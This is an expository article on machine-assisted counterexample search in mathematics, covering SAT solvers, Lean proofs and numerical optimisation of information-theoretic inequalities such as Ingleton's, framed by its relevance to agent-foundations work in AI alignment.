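# Machine-assisted counterexample search for conjectures in AI alignment theory

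## What is a counterexample search, and what has it to do with AI alignment?

A counterexample, or witness, is a specific object that meets the hypotheses of a mathematical conjecture and violates its conclusion. A counterexample search is a systematic hunt for such an object, nowadays nearly always by computer. The practice is about as old as fast computers. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. The claim stood until Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported what a direct search on a CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the day, had turned up:

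27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224. A reader can confirm this with pencil and paper, without knowing anything about the program that found it.

### Agent foundations

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Much of the research is done directly on trained models. In the branch called agent foundations, researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, their reasoning and their concepts. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the goal as a mathematical account of what it means to be an agent, similar to Newton's account of motion. One open problem in the agenda is to prove that a process which steers the world successfully across many different environments must build a model of the environment it is in. Another line of work in agent foundations concerns natural latents, which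 are variables that capture what several observations have in common.

Claims like these tend to remain conjectures for a long time, and experiments on trained models do not settle them. Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that the powerful agents in question do not exist yet, and that current models do not show the phenomenon the theory is about. Experiments also fall short because a conjecture about all probability distributions or all programs covers infinitely many objects, while a trained model is a single object that probably doesn't meet the idealised hypotheses.

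A long reply to Altair's essay objects that humans and current models are both somewhat agent-like and can both be tested, so a theory that explains nothing about either deserves little trust. This seems right about definitions, because only testing real systems can show whether a definition of "agent" picks out anything that matters. The objection is much weaker against theorems, because whether a conclusion follows from a set of definitions is a mathematical question that a counterexample can answer.

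Whether a conjecture is true matters because alignment researchers intend to build on the field's theorems. The 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, as quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, describes a plan to find impossibility results and necessary conditions for aligned systems, then use them to design safe architectures. A false lemma would undermine any later result or design that depends on it.

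### One object against a claim about all of them

One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture about all cases, however many other cases support it. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negation of "for all x, P(x)" is "there is an x for which P(x) fails", which can be established by exhibiting one x\* and showing that P(x\*) fails. The paper's example is the claim that every continuous function is differentiable. A billion differentiable functions would not prove this claim, but the absolute value function refutes it because it is continuous and has a corner at zero.

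Most real conjectures include hypotheses and have the form "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)". A counterexample must therefore satisfy H and violate C.

Any search for a witness has four parts.

A counterexample search needs a precise statement to test. A program can't test "good planners have world models" until someone defines "planner", "good" and "world model". Much of agent foundations still lacks such definitions. The research group Dovetail says in *Our research agenda* that its problems lack well-defined success criteria because part of the task is to find the definitions.

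A counterexample search needs a **space of candidates**. For Euler's conjecture, the candidates are sets of whole numbers. For a conjecture about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), they are all the graphs that can be made by drawing or omitting each possible line. Twenty points allow 190 lines and hence 2¹⁹⁰ graphs, or about 10⁵⁷. That is too many to try them all, so the search needs guidance.

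A **score** measures how close a candidate comes to breaking the conjecture. If the conjecture says that f(x) ≤ g(x), the obvious score is f(x) − g(x), and any positive value is a refutation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a version for graphs in which a program learns by trial and error which lines to add or delete. The program is rewarded mainly for the size of the violation, with a bonus for preserving properties such as connectedness and a penalty for complexity. Not every problem has a useful score. For example, finding four fifth powers whose sum differs from another fifth power by 1 gives little hint of where an exact solution lies.

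The **checker** decides whether a proposed witness really violates the conjecture. It must be rigorous, although the score can be rough because it only guides the search. If a program working with rounded decimals reports a violation of 0.00000000000001, that may be only rounding error.

The approach is trustworthy because the search and the check are separate. The search can be a lucky guess, a neural network or a buggy script, because the result's validity depends only on the check. Mathematicians call data a certificate if they let someone else confirm a result without trusting the search that produced it. A witness is often its own certificate, as with Lander and Parkin's equation.

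### Proof assistants and Lean

When the check is itself a long argument, a proof assistant can do it. In *The internals of Lean*, van Doorn (2024) distinguishes three kinds of mathematical software. A computer algebra system calculates efficiently and is right most of the time. An automated theorem prover takes a statement and either finds a proof or fails. A proof assistant takes a statement together with a proof, both written by the user, and checks the proof.

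Lean is the proof assistant that matters most here. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean's is called formalisation. A proof in Lean is code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that the code proves exactly the given statement. According to Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), the reference kernel is about 8,000 lines long, and Mathlib, a shared library that new proofs can draw on, contains more than 266,000 theorems.

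A small example shows what a witness looks like in Lean. The number 3 is odd if some whole number k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. The proof consists of a witness, the number 1, and a verification that 3 = 2·1 + 1. A formal refutation also consists of an object and a proof about it, in this case that the object meets the conjecture's hypotheses but violates its conclusion. Li and colleagues train language models to produce such refutations by first guessing a counterexample in ordinary prose and then writing the Lean proof.

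Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. No amount of engineering removes this limit. Lean's kernel can also have bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement, even a false one, past the kernel.

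### Measures of information

Several conjectures in later sections are inequalities between quantities from information theory, which are defined here following Scarlett (2025) in *Information Theory*. All variables take finitely many values, and logarithms are to base 2, so the quantities are in bits.

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ (1/P(x)), summed over the values x.

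A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X after learning Y.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty in X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a third variable Z:

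I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Scarlett describes D(P‖Q) as roughly the number of extra bits per symbol needed to compress data from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, D(P‖Q) is about 0.208 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.189. The mutual information between X and Y is the divergence of their joint distribution from what it would be if they were independent.

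### A worked example

Take the following claim: *conditioning never increases mutual information*. In symbols, I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y) for all X, Y and Z.

The claim is tempting because the matching statement for entropy, H(X|Z) ≤ H(X), is a theorem. Learning Z can't make one more uncertain about X on average, so one might expect that it can't increase the information two variables share either.

The formula is the precise statement. If each variable is a single bit, the space of candidates is the set of all lists of eight probabilities that add up to 1, with one probability for each combination of the three bits. The score is I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Y), and the checker is a hand calculation.

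Now let X and Y be independent fair bits and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Four of the eight combinations can occur:

| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

X and Y are independent, so I(X;Y) = 0. Suppose an observer learns Z. X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(X|Z) = 1. If the observer then learns Y as well, X follows at once: it equals Y when Z is 0 and differs from Y when Z is 1. So H(X|Y,Z) = 0, and

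I(X;Y|Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The score is 1 and the claim is false. Tulsiani (2025) works through the same example in *Information and Coding Theory* and notes that I(X;Y|Z) can be at most 1 bit here.

Encryption illustrates this. Let X be a one-bit message, Y a random one-bit key and Z the encrypted message. The key alone gives no information about the message, but someone who also has the encrypted text can use it to recover the whole message. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) reports that the three variables hold 2 bits of information in total, and that X and Y together share 1 bit with Z, although X and Y share none with each other.

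The reversed inequality is false too. If X, Y and Z are copies of the same fair bit, then I(X;Y) = 1 and I(X;Y|Z) = 0, so conditioning can also remove mutual information.

What does save it is an extra hypothesis. The chain rule allows two ways of splitting up what Y and Z jointly reveal about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

If X and Z are independent once Y is known, I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Then I(X;Y|Z) equals I(X;Y) − I(X;Z), which is at most I(X;Y), so the claim holds. Any counterexample must therefore violate this independence hypothesis. In the exclusive-or example, I(X;Z|Y) = 1, the largest value possible for single bits. Li and colleagues use this relationship in reverse to create practice problems. They take proved theorems, delete one hypothesis from each, and ask a model to find a counterexample to the result, which gave them about 575,000 candidate problems. Some of the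 resulting statements are still true, because a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need.

### What one witness can refute

The exclusive-or example needed a single distribution because of the logical form of the claim. Other forms are harder to refute.

One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture of the form "for all finite objects, P", provided that a finite calculation can test P. Euler's conjecture and the claim about conditioning both have this form, which suits machine search best.

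**"There is a constant C that works for all objects."** An example is the claim that KL divergence, though not symmetric, is symmetric up to a constant factor, meaning that for some C, D(P‖Q) ≤ C · D(Q‖P) whenever P and Q give every outcome some positive probability. For the pair of coins above, the ratio D(P‖Q)/D(Q‖P) is about 1.1, which rules out C = 1 but not C = 2. If Q instead lands tails with probability 0.01, the ratio rises to about 2.5, and at one in a million it is about 9. Each pair rules out some constants, but a larger one could still work. Refuting the claim requires a family of pairs whose ratio grows without limit, and a proof that it does. If ε is the probability of tails under Q, then D(P‖Q) = ½ log₂(1/(4ε(1−ε))), which grows without limit as ε approaches 0, while D(Q‖P) never exceeds 1.

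A search can find the first few members of such a family, and a person or a program may then spot the pattern. Those few examples don't prove that the growth continues. A single witness is enough, however, if it makes the right-hand side zero and the left-hand side positive, because the inequality then fails for every constant. For example, the exclusive-or bits refute the claim that I(X;Y|Z) ≤ C · I(X;Y) because I(X;Y) is zero and I(X;Y|Z) is positive.

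**Claims about all algorithms, or about what happens as size grows,** usually need an argument to refute them. A counterexample to "every algorithm fails on some input" would be an algorithm that never fails, and confirming that it never fails means proving a claim about infinitely many inputs. Altair's problem about world models is similar. A process that succeeded across many environments without modelling any of them would refute the conjecture, but someone would have to prove that it succeeds in all of them. If a conjecture says that an inequality holds for all sufficiently large n, a violation at n = 1,000 doesn't refute it, because the inequality might hold for every larger n.

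Search is still useful in such cases because it can suggest the algorithm or pattern that the argument is then about. Restricting the class of programs can also make the problem finite again. For example, modal agents are idealised programs that choose their moves based on what they can prove about an opponent's source code, and a finite calculation determines how any two of them will act against each other.

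## How does a SAT solver find a counterexample or rule one out?

A SAT solver can often settle a conjecture about finitely many objects even when there are far too many to try one by one. It takes a logical formula and decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes the formula true. The formula is satisfiable if such a choice exists and unsatisfiable if none does. To test a conjecture, researchers write a formula whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples. If the solver finds a solution, the conjecture is false. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the conjecture is true of every object the formula covers.

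### A small case

Take n points, join every pair with a line, and colour each line red or blue. The conjecture is that there is always a triangle whose three sides have the same colour.

Each line gets a variable, which is true if the line is red and false if it is blue. Two conditions prevent a one-coloured triangle on points 1, 2 and 3:

x₁₂ ∨ x₁₃ ∨ x₂₃

¬x₁₂ ∨ ¬x₁₃ ∨ ¬x₂₃

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so the upper line requires a red side and the lower line a blue one. Each line is a clause, a condition that lists alternatives and requires at least one of them to hold. A SAT solver takes as input a list of clauses that must all hold at once.

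Five points have 10 lines and 10 triangles, so the formula has 10 variables and 20 clauses. One solution places the points at the corners of a pentagon and colours the five sides red and the five diagonals blue. The lines of each colour form a single loop through all five points, so neither colour contains a triangle. The conjecture is therefore false for five points. Six points have 15 lines and 20 triangles, so the formula has 15 variables and 40 clauses. This formula has no solution, so the conjecture is true for six points.

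### How the solver searches

A solver could settle the case of six points by trying all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colourings, but trying every assignment is infeasible for a formula with thousands of variables. Solvers save work through unit propagation. Once all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one must be true. For example, if a solver has coloured lines 12 and 13 red, line 23 must be blue, because triangle 123 must have at least one blue side.

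When nothing more follows, the solver branches by guessing the value of some variable. Say it guesses that line 14 is red. Lines 24 and 34 must then be blue, for the same reason as line 23. Triangle 234 is now entirely blue, which is a conflict.

A simple search would undo the last guess and carry on. Modern solvers first trace the conflict back to the guesses that caused it and add a new clause:

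¬x₁₂ ∨ ¬x₁₃ ∨ ¬x₁₄

This learned clause follows from the original ones, and it keeps the solver from repeating the mistake elsewhere in the search. The same reasoning works for any three lines from point 1 and for either colour. There are ten ways to choose three of the five lines, so a solver could learn 20 such clauses. No colouring satisfies all 20, because at least three of the five lines must share a colour. This argument is essentially the textbook proof for six points.

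Symmetry can make a solver do the same work many times. Swapping red and blue turns any solution into another solution, so we can assume line 12 is red and halve the search. There are also 720 ways to renumber the six points. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), a survey, describes a framework called SAT Modulo Symmetries for problems like this. While the solver builds a graph, a helper program makes it abandon any partial graph that has a renumbered copy earlier in a fixed ordering.

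For the hardest problems, researchers split the search into cubes. A cube is a set of guesses fixed in advance, such as "line 13 is red and line 14 is blue". If the cubes together cover every possibility, many computers can work through them in parallel. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used one solver to choose the cubes and another to solve them. The first tries each candidate guess and measures how much it simplifies the formula. The second learns clauses as just described.

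### Checking that there is no solution

A solution is easy to check, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" could come from a bug in the solver. Solvers therefore log the clauses they learn. The log ends with the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never be true.

A separate program, the checker, goes through the log one entry at a time. For each new clause, it assumes the clause is false and applies unit propagation. If a conflict results, the clause follows from what came before. To check the learned clause above, it assumes that lines 12, 13 and 14 are all red. Unit propagation then forces lines 23, 24 and 34 to be blue, which produces the conflict in triangle 234. The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than a solver. For six points, a log of 26 entries is enough, consisting of the 20 clauses about point 1 and six more that lead to the empty clause.

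The standard format for these logs, DRAT, also lets a solver delete clauses and add certain clauses that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Symmetry breaking needs these added clauses. For example, "line 12 is red" does not follow from the colouring formula, but if the formula has a solution, it has one in which line 12 is red.

Checkers can have bugs too, so researchers have written some checkers in proof assistants and proved that these checkers accept only correct logs. A verified checker still can't be used to establish that the formula expresses the conjecture.

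### Three open problems

Heule and colleagues asked whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, meaning three numbers with a² + b² = c². The encoding resembles the one for triangles. Each number has a variable that gives its part, and each triple has two clauses that prevent its three numbers from all being in the same part.

A valid split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Every valid split up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 fits in neither part. Nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers must go where they do, and that part of the proof is an enormous list of cases.

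The computation used a million cubes and about 35,000 CPU hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, so the researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte file of cubes, from which anyone can regenerate the proof in 13,000 CPU hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a rerun with a formally verified checker, which took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cubes cover every case and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that none of them has a solution. A mistake in the encoding is still possible in theory, but the program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long.

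Keller's conjecture, from 1930, claims that if identical cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians knew that this was true up to dimension six and false from dimension eight upwards. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019) proved it for dimension seven in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*.

Earlier work had reduced the question to three particular graphs. A counterexample exists in dimension seven only if one of them contains 128 points that are all joined to each other. The largest graph has about 36 million points, so a formula with a variable for each point would be unwieldy. Each point is a string of seven digits, so the researchers instead encoded the digits of the 128 points they were looking for, which needed only about 50,000 variables. They then used symmetry to split the problem into 21,557 to 38,616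 cases per graph, and the solver finished all of them in about 200 CPU hours.

A verified checker accepted every proof, including the 224 gigabytes of proofs for the largest graph. The reduction from tilings to graphs and an argument that fixes 19 digits in three of the 128 points still relied on ordinary written proofs. To test the encoding, the researchers generated the same kind of formula for dimension eight and confirmed that the known counterexample satisfies it. A mistaken extra constraint might well have excluded that counterexample.

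The third problem comes from fair division, where several people must share goods that can't be cut up. An allocation is "envy-free up to any good", or EFX, if whenever one person envies another's bundle, removing any single good from that bundle ends the envy. Whether one always exists was a central open question. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) started out believing that such an allocation always exists.

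The conjecture is that every set of preferences has an allocation that works, so a counterexample is a set of preferences for which every allocation fails. For each person and each pair of bundles, the formula has a variable that records which bundle the person prefers. Some clauses make the preferences consistent and ensure that extra goods never make a bundle worse. Others require that, in each possible allocation, somebody still envies another person's bundle after some good is removed from it. The formula can deal with each allocation separately because a fixed number of goods can be allocated in only finitely many ways.

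For three people and seven goods, the formula has 24,384 variables. After about 30 hours, the solver found it unsatisfiable and produced a 35-gigabyte proof, which a checker confirmed. Eight goods seemed likely to take too long, because going from six to seven had raised the running time from under a second to more than a day. The team therefore picked seven comparisons between bundles, adapted from the first seven that the solver had settled in the seven-good case, and planned to go through all 128 combinations of answers. They tried a few at random, and one was satisfiable. Its solution was a set of preferences with no EFX allocation.

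The choice of comparisons needed no justification, because anyone can check the counterexample directly. Three independent programs checked all 6,561 ways to hand out the eight goods and confirmed that every one fails. The seven-good result needed more support, because a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable establishes nothing about seven goods if the formula is wrong. The team therefore proved in Lean that the formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists. They later found a more symmetric counterexample that a person can verify by hand. The question is still open for four or more people if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods.

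### From one small case to all sizes

Each of these searches covers a fixed size. For triangles and Pythagorean triples, ruling out a colouring at one size also rules it out at every larger size. If someone coloured the lines between seven points without a one-coloured triangle, deleting a point would leave such a colouring for six, and none exists.

Exhausting one case proves a general theorem only with a lemma that turns any larger counterexample into one of the size already searched. Counterexamples to Keller's conjecture don't shrink in this way, which is why the conjecture can be true in dimension seven and false in dimension eight. Likewise, EFX allocations always exist for three people and seven goods, but not always for three people and eight goods.

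Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, have proved many results in this way. The best-known theorem in the field is Kenneth Arrow's. It concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of some alternatives and return a ranking for the group. One would like such a rule to meet three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks a above b, so does the group.
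- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each person ranks a and b.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all three conditions if there are at least three alternatives. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, gave a new proof by reducing the problem to a smaller one. If a rule for four alternatives met all the conditions, they could make a rule for three by choosing an alternative a, putting it at the bottom of everyone's ranking of the other three, applying the old rule, and removing a from the result. Unanimity and independence carry over almost immediately. Non-dictatorship is harder to preserve, because someone might dictate the order of the remaining three alternatives without dictating the full ranking.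 Tang and Lin show that at least one choice of a avoids this. To reduce the number of people, they make one person always copy another, and show that this works for some pair.

Repeating these steps can shrink a rule of any size to a rule for two people and three alternatives. The steps can't reduce the number of alternatives to two, because majority vote among three people meets all the conditions with only two alternatives.

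For two people and three alternatives, there are 36 possible inputs and six possible outputs for each, so there are 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. A search program that abandoned each partial rule as soon as it broke unanimity or independence finished in less than a second. It found only two rules that satisfy both conditions, one with the first person as dictator and the other with the second. Tang and Lin confirmed the result with a SAT solver. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) gives the size of their formula as 35,973 variables.

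*Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a commentary on this work, points out that several proofs already existed and that some are more insightful than a computation. This criticism is fair when the method reproves an old theorem, but the method has also led to new theorems.

In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) studied how someone who can rank individual objects should rank sets of them. The question comes up when an action could lead to any outcome in a set and nobody knows the probabilities. They proved one lemma for a whole class of axioms, so they did not need a new one for each theorem. The lemma applies to axioms with a certain logical form, roughly those that stay true when some objects are removed. An axiom about all objects stays true, but one that requires a particular kind of object to exist may become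 false.

With this lemma, every unsatisfiable formula gave an impossibility theorem for all larger numbers of objects. The program checked about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, with up to eight objects, and found 84 theorems. One shows that four axioms cannot all hold together, although a paper published in 2000 had claimed they were consistent. Another researcher noticed the mistake in 2003 but did not prove the impossibility.

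In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) studied voting rules that choose the winner by lottery. Because probabilities are real numbers, the researchers used an SMT solver, which combines SAT solving with other kinds of reasoning, here arithmetic. They proved that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike is both efficient and strategyproof. A rule is efficient if no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none. It is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In both definitions, a gain counts only if it holds for all utilities consistent with the voters' rankings.

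The shrinking lemma is easy to prove here. We can apply a rule for large elections to a small one by adding voters who are indifferent among all alternatives, and adding alternatives that all the original voters rank last. An efficient rule never picks the added alternatives.

The small case was the hard part because four voters can rank four alternatives, with ties, in 31,640,625 ways. Treating all voters alike and all alternatives alike reduces this to 60,865, which was still too many for the solver. The researchers therefore started from a single set of rankings and added only those reachable through a few small misreports. This is enough to prove an impossibility, because if no rule works for the selected sets of rankings, none works for all of them. The constraints were satisfiable on a smaller selection, which left open whether a rule could work for all rankings.

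They then found a minimal unsatisfiable set of 94 constraints, which becomes satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. They turned this set into a proof of about 400 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked the entire argument, including the shrinking lemma.

Sometimes the lemma needed to extend a result to larger cases is missing or false. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, warn that an impossibility might hold only for odd numbers of voters. In their worked example, a solver takes less than a second to show that no strategyproof rule for three voters and three alternatives elects any alternative that a majority ranks first. They extend the result to more alternatives with a short lemma. For more voters, they know of no such lemma and would have to rely on a stronger known theorem.

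A small case can also support a general theorem less directly. Dvořák proved a result about colourings of cubes in any number of dimensions, using facts about three dimensions that Dvořák had checked by hand. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) uses the same kind of argument but does the case analysis with a SAT solver, which gives sharper bounds for every dimension.

### Testing a statement before trying to prove it

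Users of proof assistants can run small counterexample searches while they work. The tools Nitpick, for Isabelle, and plausible, for Lean, look for a counterexample to a formal statement before the user tries to prove it. Nitpick translates the search into a SAT problem over domains with only a few elements, while plausible tries random values.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. The statement is false because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. If a = 0 and b = 1, then a − b is 0, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Testing a few random values is usually enough to find such a counterexample. The user can then correct the statement, for example by adding the hypothesis that b is at most a.

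Both tools have a limited range. Li and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of higher-order logic, in which statements can be about all functions or all sets as well as all numbers. Random testing also does badly when few objects meet a conjecture's hypotheses. For example, it would almost never find four fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. With claims about all probability distributions, the difficulty is that probabilities vary continuously, so a search over a few fixed values can miss every violation.

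## How does numerical optimisation test claims in information theory?

Probabilities vary continuously, so a program can search for a counterexample to a claim about probability distributions by improving a candidate in small steps. It changes the probabilities slightly, keeps the change if the distribution comes closer to violating the claim, and repeats.

### From an inequality to an optimisation problem

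Take again the false claim that conditioning never increases mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y). A numerical search for a counterexample has four steps.

1. **Parametrise the distribution.** For three bits, a distribution is a list of eight probabilities. A program can vary eight unrestricted numbers, square them and divide each square by the total, which always gives a valid distribution.
2. **Maximise the violation.** The score is I(X;Y|Z) − I(X;Y). The program works out which small change raises it fastest, takes a step in that direction, and continues until no small change helps.
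3. **Restart from many points.** A climb ends at a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. It can even fail to start. If X, Y and Z are independent fair bits, the score is 0 and its slope is zero in every direction, so a program that begins there stops at once.
4. **Replace the decimals by exact values.** A successful climb might end with four probabilities near 0.25 and four near 0. The obvious guess is 1/4 and 0, which is the exclusive-or distribution, and a hand calculation then confirms the violation.

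The researcher also has to decide in advance how many values each variable can take. Four variables have 16 joint probabilities if each takes two values, and 4,096 if each takes eight. A search limited to two-valued variables can miss a counterexample that requires a variable with three or more values.

### Entropy vectors

A set of n variables has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each subset has a joint entropy. The list of these entropies is the entropy vector of the distribution. In the exclusive-or example, each bit has entropy 1, each pair has entropy 2, and all three together have entropy 2, so the vector is (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2).

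Mutual information and conditional entropy are sums and differences of these numbers. For example,

I(A;B|C) = H(A,C) + H(B,C) − H(C) − H(A,B,C).

*Mapping the Region of Entropic Vectors with Support Enumeration & Information Geometry* (Liu and Walsh, 2015) calls a vector entropic if some distribution produces it. The entropy region is the set of all entropic vectors. A linear inequality between entropies is true if the whole region lies on one side of the flat surface it defines, and a counterexample is a distribution whose vector lies on the other side.

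For two or three variables, mathematicians know the region exactly, apart from some boundary points. For four variables, its shape is still unknown, and František Matúš proved in 2007 that no finite list of linear inequalities describes it.

### What linear programming can prove

Shannon's basic inequalities state that entropy, mutual information and their conditional versions are never negative. Chang (2026) explains in *Improved Bounds on the Ingleton Score of Four Random Variables* that, for four variables, 28 of these inequalities imply all the others. Four have the form H(A|B,C,D) ≥ 0. The other 24 state that two variables have non-negative mutual information given none, one or both of the other two.

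The program ITIP (Information Theoretic Inequality Prover) tests whether a conjectured inequality follows from the basic ones. It rewrites the conjecture as a claim that some combination of entropies is at least zero, then minimises that combination over all vectors that satisfy the basic inequalities. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. Every local optimum of a linear program is also a global optimum, so no restarts are necessary.

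If the minimum is zero, the conjecture is true for every distribution. The solver can also supply a proof as a set of non-negative multipliers. Multiplying the basic inequalities by these numbers and adding the results gives the conjectured inequality. For example, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y,Z) follows from I(X;Z|Y) ≥ 0 with a multiplier of 1, because I(X;Z|Y) is the difference between the two sides. The multipliers are a certificate that anyone can check by addition. This is useful because linear programming can introduce numerical errors, as Guo (2024) warns in *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination*.

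If the minimum is below zero, some vector satisfies all the basic inequalities and violates the conjecture. With three variables the conjecture is then false, because real distributions come arbitrarily close to every such vector. With four variables, there may be no distribution anywhere near it. Consider this vector:

- A, B, C and D each have entropy 2.
- C and D together have entropy 4, and every other pair has entropy 3.
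- Any three variables have entropy 4, and so do all four.

It satisfies all 28 basic inequalities. But Zhang and Yeung proved in 1998 that every distribution also satisfies

I(A;B) ≤ I(C;D) + I(A;B|D) + 2I(A;B|C) + I(B;C|A) + I(A;C|B).

For the vector above, the left side is 1 and every term on the right is 0, so no distribution produces it.

Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2011) prove this inequality in *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables* by adding a fifth variable R, a copy of C. R has the same joint distribution with A and B as C does, but is independent of C and D given A and B. Such a copy always exists, so Shannon's inequalities for five variables apply, and together they imply the new inequality for the original four. Adding more copies yields more inequalities but takes much more computation. One of the team's searches, with four added variables, took an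 estimated 50 to 100 years of processor time.

When ITIP fails to prove a conjecture about four variables, the conjecture may be false, or it may be true but need copies of variables in its proof. Only a distribution that violates the conjecture, or a proof that one exists, can show that it is false.

### The Ingleton inequality

The best-studied case is an inequality that Aubrey Ingleton published in 1971:

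I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D).

Ingleton proved the corresponding statement for dimensions of subspaces of a vector space. The version above holds for variables made by taking exclusive-ors of independent fair bits, and for linear codes in communication networks. Boston and Nan (2020) write in *Violations of the Ingleton Inequality and Revising the Four-Atom Conjecture* that larger violations roughly mean a network can gain more from non-linear codes.

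The inequality is false for variables in general, and two independent fair bits, C and D, are enough to build a counterexample. Let A be 1 if both are 1, and let B be 1 if at least one is 1. If C is 0, then A must be 0, and if C is 1, then B must be 1. Either way, one of A and B is constant, so I(A;B|C) = 0. By symmetry, I(A;B|D) = 0, and I(C;D) = 0 because C and D are independent. The right side is zero, but the left side is about 0.123 bits because A and B are dependent, with B always 1 when A is 1.

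This leaves the question of how badly the inequality can fail. Dougherty and colleagues measure the failure by the Ingleton score:

score = [I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D) − I(A;B)] / H(A,B,C,D).

A negative score means a violation. Without the division, taking many independent copies of the same variables could make the violation arbitrarily large. The two coins have a score of about −0.061.

The lowest possible score matters for the whole entropy region. Ingleton's inequality has six versions, one for each choice of the pair on the left. Matúš and Milan Studený proved that if a vector satisfies all six as well as Shannon's inequalities, the entropy vectors of distributions come arbitrarily close to it. What remains unknown about the four-variable region therefore concerns vectors that violate at least one version.

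### The four-atom conjecture

Dougherty and colleagues conjectured that no distribution has a score below about −0.089373. Their candidate for the minimum has four possible outcomes, or atoms:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.350457 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.350457 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.149543 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.149543 |

This is the two-coin example, but the coins now agree about 70% of the time. The two conditional terms are still zero. I(C;D) is about 0.120, I(A;B) is about 0.288 and the total entropy is about 1.880, so the score is (0.120 − 0.288)/1.880.

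The evidence for the conjecture was numerical. The researchers ran the optimisation from random starting distributions, using variables with two to ten possible values. The best runs always ended at this distribution, a relabelled version of it, or several independent copies of it. These runs reached −0.089373 easily and repeatedly but never went below it.

The conjecture was nevertheless false. In *Entropy region and convolution*, Matúš and Csirmaz (2013) searched numerically in many directions through a three-dimensional slice of the region and collected more than five million points. One point came from four variables with four values each and 40 possible joint outcomes. Its score is only −0.078277, which does not contradict the conjecture.

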